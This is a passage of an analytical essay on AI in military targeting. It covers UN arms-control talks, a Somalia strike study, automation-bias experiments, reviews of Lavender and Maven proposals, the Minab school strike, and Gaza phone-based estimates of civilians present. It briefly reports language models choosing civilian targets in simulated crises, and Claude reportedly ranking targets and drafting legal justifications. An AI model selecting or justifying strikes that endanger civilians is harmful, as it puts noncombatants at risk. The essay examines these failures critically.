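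The wording of the demands also leaves gaps. The IDF already says its analysts may not use a tool's output as the sole basis for a target, so it could claim to comply with a ban on AI as "the basis" without changing anything. Article 36's halt covers systems that generate, identify or recommend targets. It doesn't cover presence estimates, although an estimate of zero can mean that the residents of a block get no warning. Human Rights Watch's briefing covers software for assessing civilian harm, so its moratorium probably applies to these estimates. Read literally, it might also forbid acting on an alert about a red crescent, which is almost certainly not intended. A halt on recommending targets is compatible with most of what CNA proposes if it includes an exception for tools that can only delay or stop an attack.

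### How far states have got

No state is close to accepting a binding halt at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a first resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks in Geneva, this time with the United States and Israel among the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

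The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) writes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, but reached no consensus. Russia opposed anything binding. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), published by the Geneva policy centre GCSP, describes potential for a permanent forum but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make it difficult.

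The US position hardened in the autumn. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, told the Security Council in September that the United States would reject any global control of AI. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, US diplomats said in the disarmament committee's next debate that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military AI, while Pakistan pointed out that armies were already using AI to identify targets. Supporters of regulation plan to meet again at a summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

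Voluntary work has gone further. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, set up a centre on AI and security in 2026 with money from all five major nuclear powers. It is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). Lewis has also worked with UNIDIR. *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* (Morais Figueiredo and Lewis, 2025) proposes practical steps for carrying out a political declaration on explosive weapons.

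Talks on autonomous weapons are older and more formal, but they also stalled. The ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, and nearly 100 countries pushed for such rules, according to Mother Jones. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave itself until 2028 to work out a possible accord, without deciding whether it would be binding. The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Even a strict treaty would not cover most of the software at issue. According to Bot Mutiny, the UN definition covers systems that both select and strike a target, so it excludes Maven, which only helps people choose targets.

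### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Evidence can partly answer whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm, and a study published in November 2026 by Airwars and the news site The Intercept is a rare attempt to do so with data from a war. Maven reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

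| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes and 19 reflect the higher toll per strike. The higher share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence by itself. If the fractions represent 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, chance would produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in four.

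US policy changed over the same period. In 2016 the Obama administration had already allowed air strikes to protect American and African troops, according to The War Horse. The Intercept reported in 2020 that President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, commanders could now attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group al-Shabab, not only members who threatened the United States, and fewer agencies had to vet each attack. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes.

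These changes would likely produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike even if Maven had no effect. They came nine months before Maven, so the earlier period combines about fifteen months under strict rules with nine under looser ones. Comparing only those nine months with the two years after Maven began would better separate the effect of the rules from the effect of Maven, although the number of strikes would be small.

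The counting may also have changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* acknowledges that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that the rate of civilian harm also depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation, so a rise does not necessarily reflect badly on a force.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven caused the deaths. They also can't rule out that it prevented some, since looser rules might have led to even more deaths without it. Palantir, which supplies the Maven platform, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali figures do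 not support that claim.

The study is less relevant to CNA's proposals, because Maven was meant to find more targets faster. But it suggests that accuracy alone may not protect civilians if the number of strikes rises. With 153 strikes instead of 64, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep the total at 25. A proper test would compare strikes under the same rules with and without the software, and the US military would first have to record which strikes used it.

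## Can human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

The traditional view works only if the people who review the software's proposals before a strike catch most of the wrong ones. If they don't, the force has to reduce errors earlier, in the data, the design and the thresholds, as Wolf argues it must. Researchers have tested how people respond to a machine's advice, and accounts from the wars in Gaza and Iran, many of them anonymous, describe what reviewers did under pressure.

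### Experiments on automation bias

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had some university education.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail of each pictured aircraft whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

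In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated the chance of switching at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and familiarity with AI.

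Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it is a sensible response to the information. But the label was unrelated to accuracy in the experiment, so the cadets were relying on whoever wrote it. An officer who hears that Lavender was right 90 percent of the time relies in much the same way on whoever supplied that figure.

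Reviewers can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did so in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is probably too high, because only about half the rounds carried correct advice and the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The danger is still real. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down.

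The test is hard to apply to a targeting cell. Cadets gave their own answer before seeing any advice, whereas a reviewer of Lavender's proposals starts from the software's answer. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which no army would knowingly accept. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people are more likely to miss an automated system's mistakes when it is consistently accurate. If a system is wrong in 10 percent of its proposals and reviewers miss a tenth of the errors, one wrong proposal gets through in every 100 the system makes. If the system's error rate falls to 5 percent but the reviewers relax and miss a third of the errors, about 1.7 get through.

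The experiment also measured only what people did with wrong advice. It could not measure cases where people failed to act because a machine raised no alarm, a kind of error that matters for the strike on the Minab school.

The civilian comparison group came from a 2024 study in which Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults. Automation bias in the study followed a Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers worse at catching mistakes. Also in 2024, Holbrook and colleagues had civilian volunteers decide from memory whether figures in a simulated drone mission were enemies or civilians. When a robot disagreed at random, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases. They had nothing to check the robot's answer against, whereas the cadets had just seen the aircraft's wings and tail.

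Reviewers with experience of the actual work are probably better at catching mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Three others had experts do realistic work and found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none also used experts. These results are encouraging for trained officers, but most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Judging whether a man belongs to an armed group is more like making such a prediction than like telling two aircraft apart.

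### What reviewers of Lavender's proposals reportedly did

Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about twenty seconds on a Lavender target, mainly to check that the person was male. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald, reviews of proposals from Lavender and the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation and think the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong.

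But the Post's sources described reviews that involved little or no corroboration. Two said analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another source said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. These accounts don't rule out careful reviews of other targets at other times.

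The IDF says that an analyst independently examines every proposed target and that an officer then approves it. The critics' accounts could be true even if an officer approves every target, since the officer can sign after checking only the person's sex. But if an analyst also examined each target independently, the accounts of strikes without corroboration must be wrong or describe breaches of the rules.

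A shortage of staff does not obviously explain short reviews. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the unit that produced targets, and that by 2 November 2023 the IDF said the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. If each soldier worked eight hours a day, that is roughly five hours of staff time per target. If a tenth of that time had gone to review, each target would have received about half an hour. The time available per target was lower if the unit also examined many proposals it rejected, or many names from Lavender that are not among the 12,000. Even so, the army had some choice about how to divide the time.

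An analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that the people writing the reports knew. An internal audit had found that some Arabic-language software misunderstood slang, and another source recalled that it failed to recognize when "watermelon" was code for a bomb. But a commander who did not know that software had interpreted a phone call had no reason to ask an Arabic speaker to listen to it.

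### How Maven works and how often it is right

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting platform. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, compares it to "Google Earth for war". Its map shows users the coordinates of each point, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. It can suggest targets and match them with weapons.

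The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60 percent, and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate the version in use over Iran is. They also cover only the recognition of objects in images, and a system could correctly identify every building in Minab as a building without identifying which one was a school.

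A reviewer cannot safely rely on the software's own confidence ratings either. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 percent. The general who described the system blamed its training data.

Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three other general-purpose models direct forces in 90 simulated crises, and all three chose some civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Better models have since replaced these three, and nobody reviewed the models' choices in the simulations. But the gap between the two averages suggests that a force's choice of model can greatly change how many errors reach its reviewers.

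### The strike on the Minab school

US and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9.45 am on 28 February 2026. The provincial governor said the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*. The Los Angeles Times reported that two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 students were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

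The missiles hit the buildings they were aimed at. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) infers from the pattern of damage that accurate guided weapons struck the school and separate buildings in the adjacent naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) counts the school as the thirteenth of thirteen structures that US planners had selected.

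Counts of the dead differ:

- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.
- Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).
- Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.
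- Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* gives 168 people, more than 100 of them children. Straight Arrow News cites a different Amnesty figure of 156, including 120 children.
- The Los Angeles Times reported in September that more than 150 people had died, including at least 123 children.

Iran's internet shutdown kept Human Rights Watch from speaking safely with witnesses or families. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported in March that the US government had not confirmed any toll.

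#### The outdated record

The school building was once part of the compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the database that planners draw targets from. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains.

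Several later checks could have exposed the mistake:

- **A look at newer imagery.** Natali Gbele writes on Völkerrechtsblog that officers with outdated target data are expected to consult the agency that supplies satellite images.
- **A last review before the strike.** Reviewers would normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours ahead and send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Whether anyone asked for one is unclear.
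- **Target vetting.** This optional process tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has established publicly whether it took place.
- **A civilian-harm review.** Such reviews had become routine, though not mandatory. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that no civilian-harm specialist examined the site. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had cut its team from ten people to one, and planners did not involve the group.
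- **Warnings on the records.** CNN's sources said that targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The school had a website and social media accounts, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, so identifying it did not require secret intelligence. Officials cautioned that a civilian-harm review might not have raised questions about the site, but comparing a current photograph with an old one very probably would have.

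The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior commander at the site. Other reports instead describe a fixed naval facility that planners had listed years earlier. Both could be true if someone received a tip that the commander was in a building the database already described wrongly. In that case, the planners needed to check both the tip and the building, and the mission found that they had not adequately done so.

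#### Whether anyone warned the school

Published accounts of the strike do not mention any warning to the school. In March, Fox News ran a headline about a general safety message from Central Command to Iranian civilians, concerning heavily populated areas that Iran was using for launches. Such a message would not have told teachers at the school in Minab that it was on a target list.

Because of the database error, planners would have expected a naval building to contain sailors, not civilians, and so would not have considered a specific warning. Warning sailors on the first morning of a war would also have given up surprise.

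A correct record would have taken the school off the target list, but the children would still have been in danger because the school stood less than 100 yards from a compound that the United States was about to hit with guided missiles. Amnesty International says that if US forces knew about the school, they should have considered two precautions, a night strike and an effective advance warning. A night strike looks more practical, since it would have kept the children out of danger without revealing the attack in advance.

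#### The dispute over Maven and Claude

Within three weeks, Albergotti's sources had dismissed AI as the cause and blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake and might have caught it, since software can compare images and search public listings. Gbele says early internal findings also described a human error, but she argues that the software still influenced how people processed the intelligence.

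In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry gave the Los Angeles Times a more complicated account. They said staff had entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, but the officials could not explain why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting problems in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

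On this account, the false classification was a human failure, and overreliance on the software helped it go uncorrected. Expecting an alarm that the system was never meant to give is the kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure. If there were warnings, as CNN's sources described, the failure would be different, closer to the Vincennes crew overriding a correct identification. Both failures may have happened if the warnings were attached to the database records but never appeared on Maven users' screens.

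Claude's role is less clear. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. No published evidence shows that Claude proposed or ranked the school.

#### Where the inquiry stands

In March, Central Command's chief, Admiral Cooper, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. The findings could lead to disciplinary sanctions, according to Prospect. The general submitted the results in April, but they stayed under review at Central Command. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the main inquiry had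 been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released the report. Until it does, the most detailed account of how the checks failed relies on anonymous sources.

### How much time a thousand targets leave

US forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewers may have had longer than that, because staff can examine fixed targets such as buildings beforehand. The table shows how long each review could last if reviewers checked 1,000 targets once each, working twelve hours a day on nothing else.

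| Reviewers | With two days' notice | With two weeks' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 50 | 1.2 hours | 8.4 hours |

The first row corresponds to Central Command's civilian-harm team after the cuts, and the second to the team before them. One person with two days could do little more than read each site's name, while ten people could at least open a recent image of each site and look for a playground.

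Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has boasted of even leaner staffing. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about a thousand targets for the second Gulf war, and that one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks for the Iran war. At forty hours a week, the Gulf war planning took between 52 and 104 hours per target. The Iran war planning took five minutes per target, even assuming twelve-hour days. Some of the time saved was surely clerical. But staff who spend days on a target have more chances to notice that something is wrong, and a force that cuts those hours has to add a deliberate check to make up for the lost chances.

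Reviewers need not check every target equally. If a tenth of the 1,000 records carried a warning about their age, ten reviewers with two days could spend 2.4 hours on each of those. The Minab site had also been in the database for years before anyone ordered the attack. The rush in late February explains why nobody caught the mistake that week, but not why nobody had caught it in the previous seven years.

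### Which check finds which error

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the record behind a proposal | A proposal that the record does not support | A record that is itself wrong |
| Comparing old and new images | A building that has visibly changed | A new use with no outward sign |
| Searching public sources | Schools, clinics and businesses | Places with no public listing |
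| Checking that the person is male | Women on the list | Every man wrongly listed |
| Matching the face of someone in the house | The wrong person at the address | A listed man who is not a fighter |
| Seeking a second, independent source | A civilian whose habits resemble a fighter's | A mistake that both sources share |
| Flagging old records | Entries that nobody has reviewed recently | Whether anything has changed |

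The West Point cadets did something like the first check fairly well because the evidence they needed was in the picture. At Minab, an officer who carefully reread the target record would still have found the site listed as a naval facility. Soldiers in Gaza faced a similar problem when they matched faces in homes against Lavender's database. The Post's source said the matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members of an armed group.

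Defenders of the traditional view can fairly answer that Minab requires no new theory of software, because commanders have always had to check old intelligence against current images. The second view better explains why nobody checked. Other people had left the databases unconnected, cut the reviewers and allowed staff to believe that Maven would detect stale data, and a commander could not have fixed all of that on the morning of the attack. That explanation would not cover commanders who saw warnings and approved the strikes anyway, because they had what they needed to stop and check.

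Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. The check would help with mistakes like the one at Minab if it draws on sources outside the target database, unless hurried commanders approve flagged targets anyway, as CNN's sources say they did in February.

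## Can software tell whether civilians are present?

A reviewer who confirms that a target is real still has to find out who else is in the building. To do this in Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly relied on a system that monitored an evacuation. On 13 October 2023, the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Human Rights Watch recounts that journalists then visited an army office in Beersheba and saw a map of Gaza divided into 620 sectors, with colours showing how far each had emptied. The system was tracking more than a million mobile phones.

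According to Newser's *Israel Is Tracking Those Fleeing Gaza* (2023), a general explained that the colours showed a brigade commander whether tanks or infantry could go in. A figure for a whole neighbourhood suits that decision because a tank column moves through the neighbourhood. Officers reportedly used the same kind of data for bombing, although a bomb hits one building.

### From a sector to a house

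The fullest account of the method comes from Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The army estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that reached cell towers, compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels, and applied the resulting share to each building:

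estimate for a building = prewar residents × (phone use now ÷ phone use before the war)

If phone use in a sector has halved, one model estimates that five people remain in a house where ten used to live. Seventeen soldiers and officials said officers routinely used it when they had nothing more accurate.

Officers sometimes had better methods than the phone model. Some hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or traced the phones of the building's other prewar residents, which could take more than an hour. Two people told the Washington Post, in the investigation carried by the NZ Herald, that software also counted people in drone footage. Officers seem to have fallen back on the phone model during busy periods and for low-ranking targets.

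A soldier described a cruder version to the Post. His unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The unit divided the number of people in a district, based on the phones connected to a nearby tower, by the number thought to live there. A building with an occupancy of 25 percent or less turned green on the display, and the unit could pass it to a commander for a decision.

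The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes a map on which green marked zones that up to 75 percent of residents had left. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) reports that by 2025 green meant between 0 and 20 percent remained, though this may have been a different display. Under either definition, many people could remain in a green area. If 25 percent of residents remain in an apartment block that housed sixty people before the war, fifteen people are still there, and a commander who sees only the colour cannot know that.

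### The data on the evacuation website

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like part of the system's data in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. For each of the 620 sectors, the data included population figures, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops and the total number of attacks. It also included the surnames of the largest extended families. The troop positions matched those of mid-November 2023.

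The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or what the army used them for. It also could not document when and where the army used its digital tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. The data resemble what journalists had described, so a connection is likely.

Just Security points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census. How much this distorts an estimate depends on where the formula uses the old figures. Suppose a household had eight members at the census and ten when the war began. If half the residents remain and officers apply that share to the census figure, they get four people when they should get five. But if they also calculate the share by dividing the number of people present by the district's old population, the share is too high. The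 two errors cancel out if every household has grown at the same rate.

Displacement is a bigger problem than births. *Human Toll in Gaza* (Crawford, 2025) reports that about 90 percent of Gaza's people have had to move at least once, and most of them many times. Even a perfect list of who lived in a house in September 2023 would be little help in working out who slept there a year later.

### Dead phones and crowded houses

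An invented case shows the main errors. Half the people in a sector have left, and five of the ten residents of one house are still at home. If 40 percent of the phones of those who stayed are dead, phone use in the sector falls to 30 percent of its prewar level, and the model estimates that three people are in the house. Phones were likely to go dead in Gaza because Israel had cut the power lines and the only power station had run out of fuel.

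Suppose that 15 displaced relatives have moved in, so the house holds 20 people. The model counts the newcomers' working phones but spreads them over the whole sector. If 4,000 people lived in the sector before the war, the estimate for the house rises from 3.00 to 3.02.

| What has happened | Model's estimate | People in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sector has left and every remaining phone works | 5 | 5 |
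| 40 percent of the remaining phones are dead | 3 | 5 |
| Fifteen relatives have also moved in | 3 | 20 |
| The phone network then fails | 0 | 20 |

A strike on 16 November 2023 closely resembled the case in the last row. It hit the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City, where the army said it was trying to destroy a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen relatives had lived in the house before the war. Two surviving brothers told the New York Times that 52 people were inside and that at least 42 died. The neighbourhood was largely empty by then, so Kingsley reasons that the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of civilians. Phone reception had also failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so a search for the residents' phones might have found nobody. The figure the officers had is unknown.

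Other homes were as crowded. A man who survived a strike on 7 November 2023 told Airwars that the house had two apartments with about 22 people in each. NPR's *A recent strike in Gaza was among the war's deadliest* (2024) reports that in October 2024 Israel hit a five-storey building that held well over a hundred members of one extended family. The military said it was aiming at a spotter on the roof. When NPR asked how it had calculated the risk to civilians, the military said the details were under review. These accounts all come from strikes that killed many people, so they can't show how common such crowding was. But families who lose their homes tend to move in with relatives, and a model that assumes people are spread evenly will undercount the people in those relatives' homes.

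The soldier who spoke to the Post also objected that the method ignored children without phones. That is a serious flaw if staff count each phone as one person. It matters less if they compare current phone use with prewar use, because those children had no phones before the war either. The comparison still fails when people with phones leave and people without them stay. If the younger adults take the household's phones south and the grandparents remain, the model wrongly shows the house as empty.

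The model can also overestimate how many civilians are present. A phone that seems to be in one sector may be in the next, and an empty house where ten people used to live gets an estimate of five if half the sector's residents remain. The model can therefore be wrong about nearly every house in a sector even when its total for the sector is right.

Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to the armed group Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

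### Why an average is the wrong figure for a warning

Even when the expected number of people in a home is below one, there can be a substantial chance that somebody is there. If each member of a family of ten has a 95 percent chance of having left, the expected number remaining is 0.5. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If the family always moves together, the chance is 5 percent.

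The expected number of civilians is a sensible input for judging proportionality, but the duty to warn of attacks that "may affect" civilians depends on the chance that any civilian is there. A commander might argue that a 5 percent chance is too small to require a warning, at least for one house.

The argument gets weaker over a whole campaign. Across 50 such houses, about as many as the soldier's unit assessed, the expected number of people inside is 25 whether or not families move together. If people decide independently, about 20 of the houses have someone inside. If families move together, only two or three do, but the chance that at least one of the 50 is occupied is 92 percent. An officer who approves all 50 strikes should expect to hit a family, even though any one house is probably empty. One general warning to the area might cover them all with little downside, unless it would let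 the targets escape.

Most of the reported estimates were above zero. In the practice that +972 Magazine describes, a house of ten people in a sector that had lost 80 percent of its population would be estimated to hold two. An army that accepts this estimate expects civilians in the house. It has to consider warning them, and it may forgo a warning only if the circumstances of the attack don't permit one.

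An estimate that is too low but above zero can let a strike go ahead without a more senior officer's permission. According to Kingsley, the order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. From 5 November, they needed special permission to endanger more than ten in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. A strike on the hypothetical house with 20 people in it would have needed that permission, but with an estimate of three, the decision would not have reached a more senior officer.

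### When a warning makes the next one seem unnecessary

An evacuation order can lower the estimate of how many civilians are present, which can make further warnings seem less necessary. Suppose the army tells a neighbourhood to leave and 80 percent of the people go. The estimate for each house then falls by 80 percent, and planners may think another warning is pointless. But the first warning did not work for the people who remain. Muhammad Shehada, a Palestinian analyst quoted by +972 Magazine, says they include elderly and disabled people, and orphans with nobody to help them leave. Someone who cannot walk to another town may still be able to reach the house next door if a caller says which building the army is about to hit.

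Two intelligence sources told the magazine that in May 2025 the army was bombing homes in Khan Younis that it recorded as empty or nearly empty. One of them said the whole area was green, although it clearly had not emptied. A strike there that month hit the home of the doctors Alaa and Hamdi al-Najjar, killing nine of their ten children. The father died of his wounds some days later. The army said that it had targeted suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated, but it did not say what it knew about that house.

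There is a reasonable case for monitoring an evacuation by phone. An order that moves most people out reduces the number at risk, and checking whether they have left is better than assuming so because the army dropped leaflets. The army could also argue that the order was itself the warning and that the law does not require it to repeat one. That is a fair argument where the order was recent and clear, but not all the orders were. The argument does not hold where officers have good reason to know that thousands of people stayed.

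The estimate can also fall when nobody leaves, if the software counts disconnected phones as departures. In September 2025, as Israeli tanks advanced on Gaza City, strikes on the main network lines cut off telephone and internet services in the north. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that hundreds of thousands of people had fled the city but that more were staying. The Israeli military told the Associated Press (2025) that it was reviewing the incident and did not deliberately target public communication networks. It is unknown whether the military's software counted phones this way.

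A basic safeguard would catch an outage like that one. People do not leave a city within a minute, so the software should treat a sudden drop across many sectors as missing data, keep the last good figure and note how old it is. When phones disappear over a week, it is harder to tell whether their batteries have run down or their owners are leaving.

### The legal case against the method

Just Security argues that the army broke its duty to take feasible precautions by not gathering information about civilians that it could have obtained before the strikes and, after them, by ignoring warnings about the model and not checking the results.

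The article supports the first charge partly with Israeli sources. Israel's Supreme Court called for "information which has been most thoroughly verified" in its judgment on targeted killings. After a 2002 strike killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh and 14 bystanders, a government commission stressed the need for positive intelligence on civilians near a target. It concluded that the attack might not have taken place if enough resources had gone into examining the expected harm. These statements make it harder for Israel to say that nobody expected such checks, though they are not rules of the law of war.

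The army has not publicly defended the model in legal terms. In a statement to the New York Times, it said that its methods complied with the law but did not address questions about the model. It has also told +972 Magazine that it examines each target individually and assesses the expected civilian harm. Just Security suggests that a fuller defence might be that in the first days of the war there was no practical way to get better information, that a rough estimate was better than none, and that Hamas made precautions harder by operating among civilians.

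The article concedes that this may hold for many strikes. It opens with a famous case in which statistics outperformed spying. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But their method estimated a national total. It could not have shown whether there was a tank behind a particular barn, which is the kind of question officers in Gaza were using phone data to answer.

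Without the model, an officer would probably still have had the prewar number of residents as an estimate. For the house of ten with five people at home, that number is too high, which is the cautious error, while the model's estimate becomes too low once phones go dead. But the prewar number would have been far too low for the Malaka house, so neither estimate is safe to rely on where displaced people have gathered.

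The reply also weakens over time. From November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing catastrophically imprecise assessments, according to Kingsley. In November and December, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drones to look for civilians. According to internal assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. A commander who had never heard of these problems might reasonably have trusted the figure, but the officers who received the warnings could not. If +972 Magazine's sources are right, the army was still using the same approach nineteen months into the war.

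Seven officials and soldiers said that officers often lacked the time or resources for closer surveillance. But judging by the size of the army's target unit, it had roughly five hours of staff time for each target in the first weeks, enough to spend an hour tracing residents' phones. Such a search finds only prewar residents, though, and at least 36 of the 52 people in the Malaka house were newcomers.

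### What could correct the estimates

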